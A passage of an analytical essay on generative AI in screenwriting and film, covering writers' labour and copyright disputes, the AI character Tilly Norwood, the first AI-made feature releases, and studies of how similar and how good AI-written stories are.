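It is unclear how much of the decline comes from AI. RIT's article also cites remote work as a cause, since it gives junior staff fewer chances to watch senior writers at work. In the Indian survey, the share of writers with access to meaningful mentorship fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 19 percent, but streaming services were cutting budgets in the same years. The loss of junior work is the slowest of the harms writers describe and would be among the hardest to reverse.

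### Scripts as training data

Writers grew angrier about training data in the winter of 2024–25. In *They Ate Our Scripts*, an episode of their screenwriting podcast, August and Mazin (2025) discussed the revelation that developers had trained many of the biggest AI models on film and television dialogue. Writers object that nobody asked their permission or paid them, and that the models may now compete with them for work.

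The studios usually own the copyright in American screenwriters' scripts, so in December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop the "theft". In 2026 it asked for a share of the money if a studio licenses scripts to an AI developer. August compared this with the payments writers already receive when a studio reuses their work. The guild won only written notice of such licences and the right to ask for talks about payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the contract "fairly light" on AI.

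The campaign has since moved to the courts and to software. In October 2026 the guild joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Phillips reported in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that the guild's eastern branch began offering members Cloak that month, a program that scrambles a script for most AI models but leaves it readable to people. Cloak may protect a script on its way to an agent or producer, but it can't do much for a finished film because anybody can transcribe the dialogue.

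British writers have campaigned on the same issue. Ellie Peers, general secretary of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, spoke of "industrial-scale theft", according to Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026). She was welcoming the government's retreat from a plan that would have let developers train on any copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The union's president, Jack Thorne, was much gloomier in September. *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure* (Woodley, 2026) presents his speech as a call to fight "the destruction of our profession". The title refers to the enclosures, in which English landowners fenced off common land and many of the people who had lived off it became hired labourers.

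Writers would consider it fair to be paid for the use of their scripts to train AI, but payment would not remove their other worries. A writer could be paid for old scripts and still lose the next job to a model trained on them.

### Writers who use AI

In the Indian survey, 41 percent of screenwriters used AI tools at least sometimes, and almost half did not see the technology itself as a threat. Many of them seem to find it useful while resenting how producers use it. The Writers Guild of America lets its members use AI if the employer agrees. Its guide, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, warns them that chatbots make errors and tend to flatter, and that a script they upload may become training data.

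In a summer 2025 survey of many kinds of professional writers, 63 percent had AI generate text that they then edited, while only 7 percent used it to produce text for publication (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Writers who used AI did so for 3.6 different tasks in an average week, most often with ChatGPT. Nearly half of the freelancers said that AI had reduced demand for their work. Screenwriting has its own contracts and customs, so these numbers may not apply to screenwriters, but they suggest that writers can find AI helpful and still lose work to it.

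Other writers don't want to use AI at all. Billy Ray, who wrote *Captain Phillips*, said he had "zero interest" in it, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood’s being reshaped by generative AI. What does that mean for screenwriters?* (2025). He said that he felt guilty and neurotic enough when he was working hard, and that handing the job to a machine would make him feel worse.

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, is the best-known dissenter. In January 2025 he asked ChatGPT for film ideas in his own style and those of a dozen other directors, from Ingmar Bergman to Steven Spielberg. TheWrap's *Paul Schrader ‘Stunned’ by ChatGPT’s Movie Ideas* reported that he found every idea good, original and fleshed out. He wondered why writers should spend months looking for an idea when AI could supply one in seconds. In another post, which Stanton quoted, he called AI "smarter than I am". Many commenters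 replied that the requests worked only because those directors had already made their films.

Schrader tried again in 2026 and was slightly less impressed. Singh reports in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write* that he asked for ten ideas this time and thought three were as good as his own. Three in ten is a high score when the standard is Schrader's own ideas, but a film idea is about a paragraph long and a screenplay is a hundred pages. He then had the software write an opening scene, and a stage direction about a parked BMW unsettled him because it was so like his own writing.

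Paul Schrader is enthusiastic about AI, but he doesn't reassure other writers. When an interviewer asked him in September about AI's effect on jobs, he answered, "Those jobs are gone, babe," according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*.

### Where the writers and Affleck disagree

Schrader contradicts Affleck directly, since he thinks AI has good and original ideas. Most of the worried writers don't contradict Affleck, and could accept everything he said about the quality of AI prose and still expect to earn less. They fear a future in which they repair AI drafts for a rewrite fee, which would be consistent with his claim that AI will always rely on human artistry. They also share the discomfort about training data that he expressed to Bloomberg.

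The writers disagree with Affleck about who will use the software. In his example of the late letter, a writer already has the job and asks AI for help with a small problem. Gadson and the television writer at Brookings fear that a producer will use it before hiring anybody. Affleck's comparison with visual effects doesn't address this fear, because it concerns what the tool can do rather than how employers will use it.

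Affleck also called the dread of AI excessive and expected gradual change. That is hard to reconcile with Thorne's talk of destruction, but it is compatible with the milder fears. If studios ordered a few more rewrites and a few fewer original scripts each year, they would be adopting AI slowly, and writers' incomes would still fall.

Affleck thought the guilds would manage, and the record so far supports him. August said in 2026 that the protections won in 2023 had held. John Rogers, who co-chairs the western guild's AI committee, is warier. He notes that the studios at first refused to discuss AI protections in 2023, and he expects them to underpay writers at every opportunity "if we let down our guard even a little bit". If Rogers is right, Affleck's confidence is justified only if the guild stays strong enough to threaten another strike, which is harder when its members have less work.

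## The case for AI performers and AI-made films

Affleck used Tilly Norwood as his example of a film made entirely by AI, but Particle6, the company that created the character, doesn't claim that AI can make a film on its own. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it tells clients that AI is "not the replacement for taste, judgement or storytelling", which is close to Affleck's own view. They differ over performers, since Affleck said his own company's models left performances alone, whereas Particle6 is best known for creating Norwood, an AI actress.

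### Tilly Norwood's first year

Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer who also calls herself a physicist, founded Particle6 in London in 2015. Her team went through about 2,000 versions of the AI character Tilly Norwood, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*, and released a light-hearted teaser in July 2025. Michigan Public reported that van der Velden told a British trade publication at the time that she was talking to talent agencies, and called the character "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman". Hollywood took no notice for two months. In late September, at an industry meeting in Zurich, she presented Xicoia, a talent studio for AI characters, and again mentioned the agencies. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) describes the uproar that followed.

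Emily Blunt called Norwood "terrifying" and begged the agencies to stop, Good Morning America reported. Whoopi Goldberg thought AI actors would have an "unfair advantage" over human ones. SAG-AFTRA accused the makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". Van der Velden answered on Instagram that Norwood was a piece of art, not a replacement for a human being. World of Reel reported that she compared AI to animation, puppetry and computer graphics, which she said had opened new possibilities without taking anything away from live acting.

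It is unclear how interested the agencies were. TheWrap reported that they quickly ruled out signing Norwood, but according to mxdwn, van der Velden told Deadline that she was still talking to many of them.

She has partly conceded the union's point about training. The Ankler described her as working only with licensed material, but in CP24's *Creator defends AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026) she said that "we just have to accept that it's been trained on all of us". Both can be true, because Particle6 forbids its staff to upload copyrighted work without consent but built Norwood with publicly available tools, and it knows little about what their developers trained them on. The rule therefore protects the owners of work that staff might upload, but not actors whose films were already in the training data, which was the union's complaint. Affleck's company shot its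 own training footage to avoid this problem.

### An "awareness project"

Particle6 now describes Norwood on the character's website as "an awareness project" and "not a replacement for anyone". Writing in Norwood's voice, the company says van der Velden made an actress because film-makers couldn't see how far AI had come and nobody would have read another report about it. Its message this year is that AI needs rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. The site also sells ordinary and "Anti-Tilly" hats for £18 each.

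Van der Velden described the project differently at first. "I did imagine global stardom for her, that's what she was built for," she said in the Deadline interview. By December 2025, when an interviewer reminded her of the Johansson remark, she said this was "absolutely not my plan". The awareness project looks at least partly like an explanation she found after the backlash. But she has also said she wanted to show the industry what AI could do, and creating a would-be star is a good way to do that.

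The character has been good for business. Van der Velden said in July 2026 that Particle6's workforce had grown six-fold in six months. The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* (2026) quotes her as saying in September that the company had grown eight-fold and that its work included advertising, co-productions and advice to other studios. Norwood may be worth more to Particle6 as publicity for this work than as an actress.

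Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026) reports that van der Velden told Deadline in September that she had received a huge number of offers for Norwood over the past year. She said she had refused every offer for a traditional film because the character wasn't made for that. She named none of the offers, so nobody outside the company can judge how serious they were. She told FEED (2026) that she would use Norwood only in AI productions and saw it "more as animation". On that view, Norwood competes with cartoon characters, and live-action films still need human actresses.

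The distinction is sensible, but it is only one owner's policy. Another company could make a similar character and accept the offers, within whatever limits SAG-AFTRA's contract sets. Van der Velden doesn't promise actors they will be safe either. In FEED, she advised them to get ready to do motion capture and license digital replicas of themselves, and said she couldn't rule out that AI would change the industry.

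### Who does the acting

Particle6 announced on 6 July 2026 that Norwood would star in the comedy-drama *Misaligned*. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) quotes the synopsis, in which an AI being with no body or childhood falls under the influence of "a seductive rogue bot from the dark web". The AI being develops its own desires, becomes famous, and grows ashamed of having been built out of everybody else.

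The film doesn't exist yet. It was in early development in July, when van der Velden hoped to finish it within 12 months. Particle6 still listed it as "in development" in late September. Norwood has otherwise appeared in short pieces, such as an audition tape and a music video, and as a chatbot. The chatbot took questions at the Zurich festival in September. In an earlier interview, it kept switching between English and Cantonese, according to The A.V. Club.

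The music video, released in March 2026, gives the best idea of how much of Norwood is human. According to TheWrap, Van der Velden "played" the character herself through motion capture, in which cameras or sensors record a performer's movements and software transfers them to a digital figure. So a trained actress supplied the movement, while AI supplied the face and, TheWrap reported, the song. This arrangement fits Van der Velden's comparison with puppetry well.

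Particle6 plans to have directors, writers and editors work alongside AI specialists on *Misaligned*, TVBEurope reported. The company has retrained its team of more than 30 film-makers, actors and technologists and also wants to bring in outside crew, according to Televisual. Van der Velden says that well-known Hollywood directors, writers and actors are learning to use AI with her company, but she won't name them because she fears a backlash against them. She told IBC that AI could support this kind of film "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement, and time". Particle6 sells training and advice, so it benefits from saying that the work takes skill, but the music video supports her claim.

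She expects audiences to care about an AI character because they have always cared about invented ones. But a cartoon character usually has a human voice and an animator who chose each expression. Damon argued to Rogan that Dwayne Johnson's hospital scene came out of Johnson's memories of his parents, which software doesn't have. That objection applies fully to a Norwood generated from a written description, but only partly to one played through motion capture, because the performer has memories to draw on.

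### Films by small teams

Some film-makers want to go beyond AI actors and have small groups make whole features without cameras, sets or a studio's money. Fantasy films with elaborate creatures and cities have needed very large budgets, which financiers seldom risk on an unknown director or a peculiar story. If 30 people can produce any image they can describe, many more peculiar stories could reach an audience. Zack London, who makes satirical science fiction shorts under the name Gossip Goblin, regards AI as a new kind of computer graphics that lets him do things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". Affleck made much the same case for cheaper production in 2024.

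Whether small teams can do this depends on the video generators. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a clip step by step. Developers train these models by adding noise to real captioned clips and having the model predict the noise, so that the software can subtract it.

The frames also have to be consistent with one another. A typical system divides the clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames, and compares every block with every other one while it removes the noise. These comparisons help keep a red scarf red throughout the clip. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blocks. A 30-second clip has six times as many blocks as a five-second clip, so it needs 36 times as many comparisons. That is one reason clips are short. The tools Particle6 was using in July could make at most 30 seconds at a time.

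The limit on clip length is a smaller problem than making the clips match, because most shots in a film last only a few seconds. If the average shot is five seconds long, a 90-minute film has 1,080 of them, and a 30-second generator could make nearly any of these in one go. Matching them is much harder because the generator begins each clip from fresh noise. Film-makers can give it reference pictures or the last frame of the previous shot, but small differences still appear. Even if the heroine's face came out right in 95 percent of the 1,080 shots, it would be slightly different in the other 54. A person has to notice each error, generate the shot again and choose among the results. A long dialogue scene is harder still, since two faces, two costumes, a room and a mood must all stay consistent across dozens of cuts.

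### The fight on the roof

In February 2026 the Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. He made it with Seedance 2.0, a new video generator from TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and said he had given it only a "two line prompt" (Deseret News, 2026). Millions of people watched the clip. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accused ByteDance of infringement.

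Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, wrote, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He predicted that "in next to no time" one person at a computer would be able to create a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood release, World of Reel reported. His fear goes well beyond that of the writers who expect to repair AI drafts for a rewrite fee, because the person he describes wouldn't need to hire anybody.

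The clip was weaker evidence than Reese thought. In *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, Redmond (2026) drew on the work of the software developer Aron Peterson to dispute that a two-line prompt had produced the scene. Even if Robinson's account is right, the clip shows only 15 seconds of punching. The generator has probably also learned from thousands of pictures of Cruise and Pitt, which may have made them easier to keep consistent from shot to shot than an invented character.

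Video generation improved in 2026. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which rates generators on a scale like the one used for chess players. Seedance 2.0 came first at turning a still picture into video with matching sound, with 1,182 points to 1,168 for HappyHorse-1.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A 14-point lead means that viewers would prefer Seedance's clip about 52 times in 100. HappyHorse led the other three categories, so at least two companies had reached about the same level. ByteDance lists remaining weaknesses in Seedance 2.0, including unstable details and difficulty with keeping several subjects consistent and with complex editing effects. These faults matter far more in a feature film than in a 15-second fight.

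### Two features in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which opened in October 2026, was the first AI-generated feature to get a cinema release in China. Bona Film Group made it for $1.5 million. Ganglani (2026) reported in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* that it had taken about $180,000 by the Monday after it opened. That was 12 percent of its budget, before deducting the cinemas' share of the takings.

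The film earned little despite a wide release, with more than 10,000 showings on its first day, according to Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*. Even if it had earned all its money that day, each showing would have brought in about $18 on average, the price of a few tickets. A reporter from the news agency AFP counted four people at one screening. One audience member said the film fell short of those made by people but that a later AI film might be worth the ticket price. On Chinese social media, one user claimed to be traumatised and another admired how cheaply AI lets people tell stories. Jiang Defu, Bona's chief operating officer, defended the film as a first attempt.

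Nearly 100 people spent two years on the film, so they must have begun with much weaker generators than those available at the end. A team starting today could probably work faster, but viewers had no reason to make allowances for that. Nor were they simply insisting on expensive films, since a $200 animated film had already been a hit in China the same year.

London's first feature, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. AI generated every image. The headline of CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) doesn't account for the Chinese film, but London's seems to be the first fully AI-made film to get a major US release. It tells four connected stories about a declining Earth. In one, a man and a mollusc fight to the death in a virtual world. London calls the film "fairly critical of technology and AI" and says the irony is deliberate.

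About 31 people made the film, working 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts,' made by about 31* (2026). If they all worked 50 weeks, the film took 93,000 hours, or about 46 years for one person working full-time. The crew was still small by Hollywood standards. Human actors perform all the voices, and people also made the music. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, adds that London had a co-writer, along with editors, animators and foley artists, who create everyday sounds such as footsteps. London denied that he had "clicked a button and out came a movie".

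Edward Saatchi, whose AI company Fable Studios produced the film, has been selling it to cinemas. He tells doubtful owners that it is "human-made", with a human story and a human team, and he calls it animation because they are more comfortable with that. But in November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft.

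No critics had reviewed the film by the end of its first weekend. The audience comments that Camp collected ranged from "bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant" to "boring, bad visuals, poor script writing". A third person, who loved AI content, found the film mostly beautiful but felt sleepy because the story was lacking. Camp warned that some of these people may not have seen the film. If the third comment is typical, the film's main weakness was its story, which people wrote.

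### Affleck's prediction against the record

Siegler first read Affleck's prediction to mean that AI could not make a complete film. If Affleck meant that nobody would release a feature made entirely of AI-generated images, he was wrong, because one came out before the end of the year. He was right about London's film if he meant that AI would not do the whole job, since people wrote the story, performed the voices and edited it. The Chinese film needed nearly 100 people. Affleck's closing remark to Rogan, that AI would rely on "the human artistic aspects", describes both productions fairly well.

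Reese's prediction has been less accurate so far. London, an experienced AI film-maker with good reason to work alone if he could, needed about 30 colleagues. But Reese set no date, and crews may shrink quickly as generators get better at keeping characters consistent.

Affleck's scepticism looks stronger on whether people want to watch these films. *Sanxingdui* was readily available to the Chinese public, but few people went to see it. Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public was "highly skeptical" about AI in major features. He doubted that people would go to the cinema for one unless it matched *Avatar* or *Nezha 2*, though he thought such films might find an audience on streaming services. Even partial use of AI can annoy people. Loynds noted that viewers online had mocked Affleck's own *Animals* for its AI. However,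 online mockery is a poor measure of a whole audience, and we can't tell from one flop how much of the problem was AI and how much was the film itself.

The evidence is different for microdramas, serials with very short episodes watched on a phone. Ganglani cites figures from the Chinese business magazine *Caixin* showing that companies released more than 120,000 microdramas in China in the first quarter of 2026, and that AI generated over 95 percent of them, up from almost none a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many people watched, and a serial that costs as little as $3,000 doesn't need many viewers to pay for itself. But Rosen sees a general acceptance of AI in short films. This doesn't contradict what Affleck said about movies, but it is less reassuring for people who make a living from formulaic serials, where the writers' argument suggested that good-enough AI work would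 sell first.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* goes on wide release on 22 January 2027, and some of the big US cinema chains have agreed to show it. London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, and Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, reported that the film was relying on his existing fans. Saatchi compares it to *Iron Lung*, a successful film that a YouTuber distributed himself. A hit would be hard to interpret, because London's fans may be coming for him more than for AI. A flop would be more informative, since it would mean that even a film with a ready-made audience couldn't sell enough tickets.

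## Whether AI can write more than average stories

Affleck combined two claims about AI writing, that it "goes to the mean" and that it is unlikely to be meaningful, but one can be true without the other. Most detective novels follow a few familiar patterns, and some of those novels are excellent. Researchers can measure how similar stories are by comparing many of them, but readers have to judge quality. Whether a story is meaningful may depend on who wrote it as well as on its content.

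### Why the commonest choice gains ground

Affleck's phrase is too imprecise to test as it stands. The worry is about the mode, which is the most common value in a set, rather than the mean. A language model's stories will be alike if the most likely continuations of a text have too large a share of the probability.

Suppose a model can open a family drama in five ways, with the starting probabilities in the table below. Post-training can sharpen such probabilities. A simple way to imitate this is to square each one and rescale the results to total 100 percent. The squares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 add up to 2,658. The funeral accounts for 1,600 of that, so its probability rises from 40 to about 60 percent. The last column repeats the step.

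| Opening | At the start | Squared once | Squared twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funeral | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| A letter | 25% | 24% | 13% |
| A wedding | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| A car breakdown | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| A burglary | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |

All five openings remain possible, but the funeral comes up far more often. The chance that two people making the same request get the same opening rises from 27 percent to 43 percent, and then to 73 percent. But a story involves many choices. If sharpening raises the probability of the most common option to 60 percent at each of ten choices, the model would choose that option every time in only about one story in 165. We should therefore expect the stories to resemble each other strongly, but few to be exact copies.

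Setting a model's temperature to 0.5 squares the relative probabilities of the possible next tokens. One common post-training method can do the same to whole answers. It rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The best balance between the two makes an answer's new probability proportional to p × e^(r/b), where p is its old probability, r is its reward and b is the weight of the penalty. If raters like familiar text, part of the reward may grow with the logarithm of p. If that part is a × log p, it changes the factor p to p^(1 + a/b), which is p squared when a and b are equal.

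Raters seem to like familiar text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cite researchers who argue that this preference is a pervasive cause of sameness. Another group traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to data on raters' preferences rather than to the text the models first learned from.

### How alike the stories are

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) provides the most useful comparison between AI and human stories. It measures narrative diversity, meaning how much the stories from one source differ in theme, events and outcome. Thennal and Hatzel took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and amateur writers answer with stories. For each prompt, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted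 within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer had much time to borrow from the other. Ten language models then each wrote two stories for each prompt.

In each comparison, a judge read a reference story and decided which of two others told the more similar story. Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these sets and agreed with each other 86 percent of the time. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a human's story and a different model's, the annotators picked the model's story in 91 percent of judgements.

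Software made the full set of 53,240 comparisons. GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and another program measured how similar these were between stories. The software's choices matched the annotators' 82 percent of the time. When a comparison included a second story from the same model, that story was the closer match 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. For people, the figure was 30.8 percent.

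A figure of about 50 percent would mean that two stories from one source were no more alike than any other pair, not that they shared half their text. The human result is below that chance level, which means a second human story was usually further from the first than a model's story was. We would expect this if human stories were scattered across a map and the models' stories lay near the middle, because the squared distance between two randomly scattered points is on average twice the squared distance from one of them to the centre.

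Thennal and Hatzel write of a generic "mean" narrative, so Affleck's phrase fits the results better than the mechanism alone would suggest, and it fits the strongest models best. When an AI judge compared people only with four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the human figure fell to 6.8 percent. With three versions of a much smaller model, the figure was 50 percent, because that model's stories were completely unlike human ones.

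The usual ways of making AI stories more varied did little. The researchers showed the models all the earlier AI stories and asked for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became somewhat less alike, but they were still much closer to other AI stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made a clear difference only to the version with the least post-training. The researchers tested temperature only on the small model, so the result is weak evidence about the leading ones.

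The people in this study were amateurs, and a story of 200 to 300 words has room for only one situation and perhaps a twist. The comparison is also a little unfair, because two human stories had different authors, while two stories from the same model in effect shared one. A single Reddit user might also repeat himself. But that can't explain why stories from different models resembled each other. When a model's story was the reference and the comparison included a human story, the human story was the closer match only 9 to 17 percent of the time.

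The similarity of AI-written stories may hardly matter for a single film, since the studio needs only one story and can pick the best. It matters more over a year's development, because ten models asked for a thriller may not produce the variety that ten writers probably would.

### What post-training removes

Affleck said that AI writing by its nature goes to the average. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar claim by following one model, OLMo 32B, through its training. Its developers have released copies from each stage, so the researchers could compare the raw model with versions trained first on sample answers, then on ranked pairs of answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check.

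They cut off published stories partway through and had each version write the rest. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a free website. A program then labelled the main emotion in every sentence. The table gives the approximate results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion | Human endings | Raw model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
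| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training changed the model's stories from more melodramatic than human ones to less melodramatic. It also reduced the variation in style between stories from about six times the human level to about half of it. Human writers tend to stay on a subject for several sentences and then jump to another. The post-trained model shifted subject more evenly from sentence to sentence, although its average shift was no smaller.

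The model's endings also varied less with the kind of story it was continuing. In the human endings, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41 percent of sentences in *The New Yorker* and around 25 percent in the other two collections. After post-training, the model's three sets of endings were within 3.3 percentage points of each other.

The researchers rejected the idea that post-training merely does what a good editor does, by cutting excess and making the tone consistent. They had good reason to, because the finished model's writing differed most from the stories in *The New Yorker*, which employs editors.

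Affleck described the products he named fairly well but was probably wrong about the cause. The raw model was erratic, and much of the narrowing came from how its developers trained it afterwards, which they could do differently. Some researchers have already tried rewarding answers that are both good and unusual, though a company whose chatbot is used mostly for office emails may see little reason to do so.

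Li, Zhu and colleagues gave instructions in chat form only to the later versions, which may account for part of the first change. The same muting of emotion appeared in three other families of models, but the checks didn't show at which stage it happened. The study also has no reader opinions on whether the endings were flat, and it didn't test screenplays.

### How much of the sameness comes from the prompt

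*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a paper by Jiang and colleagues, reported that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Any two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike, though, whoever writes them.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and reanalysed many of the original answers. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the old ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the old ones. These results hardly make the models look more original. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics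 they tried, so the choice of topic favoured the original argument.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that nobody had given people the same task. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human volunteers might well do the same. The researchers ran a small pilot with volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that most of the answers had come from AI.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using as its baseline pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, and found that between 20 and 32 percent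 of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains under the stricter test.

Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made their answers more varied by several measures. Among the answers that an AI judge could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, which fits Thennal and Hatzel's finding that asking for a different story does little to change what happens in it.

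In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) tried to separate the effect of prompts from the effect of models' habits. He used 51,240 stories that five models wrote from 10,248 shared prompts, with existing data on 213 features of each story, such as who narrates it and how it ends. He compared the distance between two models' stories on the same prompt with the distance between their stories on similar prompts. His index is the proportion by which the first distance is smaller than the second. If the distances were 30 and 50, the index would be (50 − 30) / 50, or 0.4.

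The actual figure was 0.41, but it fell to 0.25 when he kept only the prompts with a very close match. In a separate sample of 40 prompts, the index was 0.38 with the original coding and 0.19 after he reviewed and recoded 14 of the features himself. With his coding, the results for plot, events and the release of information were too uncertain to show any convergence.

Sedaghat Payam's audit is a useful warning about measurement, because two ways of coding the same stories gave answers that differed by half. It is weaker evidence about the models' habits. The index necessarily falls as the prompts become more similar, and with identical prompts it would be about zero however alike the stories were. People writing on a shared prompt would probably score above zero too, and the audit included no human stories. Thennal and Hatzel's study is better evidence on this point because its human writers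 answered the same prompts as the models. It remains good evidence that AI stories are more alike than human ones, at least when they are very short.

### Imitating fifty authors

A reader of one story doesn't see the many others that resemble it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested how good individual pieces of AI writing can be by comparing 28 trained writers with three language models. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing, and several had won major fellowships or book contracts. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, in passages of 200 to 450 words. They could choose their authors, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

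Each writer received 20 extracts from an author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. The researchers then bought the books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers judged the results without knowing which were AI, and the writers never judged their own passages. A majority vote decided each comparison.

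| What the judges compared | Prompted AI's share of wins | Fine-tuned AI's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, expert judges | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Quality, lay judges | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, expert judges | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, lay judges | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The experts' view of prompted AI was close to Affleck's, since they preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases. Fine-tuning reversed their preference. Lay judges favoured AI for quality whether it was prompted or fine-tuned, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't consider one of those results, 56 percent, a clear preference. The lay judges also disagreed with each other a good deal. They tended to favour passages that flowed and were easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences, were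 "so unbearably long". The experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and quoted particular lines.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI prose has to be average. Fine-tuning a model from 2024 seems to have removed the clichés and over-decorated phrases by which the experts had recognised AI. But the model was imitating existing authors. When fine-tuned on Marilynne Robinson, it may still tend toward an average, that of Robinson's own writing. The human writers were imitating too, so the comparison didn't test AI against their own best work.

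### From a passage to a screenplay

A 450-word passage is about 2 percent of a feature screenplay, which has roughly 20,000 words. The length matters because much of a screenwriter's skill lies in connecting distant parts of the script, such as a joke on page 10 that becomes painful on page 90. The writers and the models also received instructions describing what happened in each passage, so neither had to invent a plot. And film audiences hear the dialogue and see the action but don't read the script, so well-written description does little for them.

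Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that such short passages may not reflect plot, structure or character development. They defend the length by arguing that a writer has to sustain the same voice and quality throughout a longer work. That is true, but sustaining them is harder than achieving them in a short passage. They also thought it "merely a matter of time" before AI could write coherent long works.

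Researchers have begun to test AI-written scripts directly, using various methods. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (Cao, Yang and Wang, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 the first half of 53 Chinese film scripts and had it write the rest in instalments. An AI judge scored the similarity to the real second half at 81 out of 100 for format but only 30 for plot events. A script can have more than one good continuation, so the low plot score isn't a failure. The result mainly suggests that a script's layout is easy for AI to get right.

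In another automated test, seven models wrote scenes from summaries of 100 classic films. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) found that all seven scored below the original scripts with only a plain prompt, and that detailed instructions on dialogue and plot raised their scores considerably. But some of the scoring is questionable. One measure gives a character higher marks when his mood changes little from one line to the next, so a well-written quarrel would lower the score.

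Professional judges are a better guide. In *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), a study by Lei, Zong and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, more than 20 experienced television screenwriters scored versions of 32 scenes from four series without knowing who or what had written them. On a 12-point scale, the human scenes averaged 9.75 (excellent). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.95 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 6.69 (both around acceptable), while Alibaba's own system scored 8.06 (good).

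In that system, a model trained on a large collection of novels and scripts first writes the scene as a story, describing only what a camera could show or a microphone could pick up. For example, it would write that a man stared at a cracked photograph with his jaw tight, not that he was consumed by regret. Another model then converts the story into a script. When one model wrote the script in a single step, even the best version scored only 5.13.

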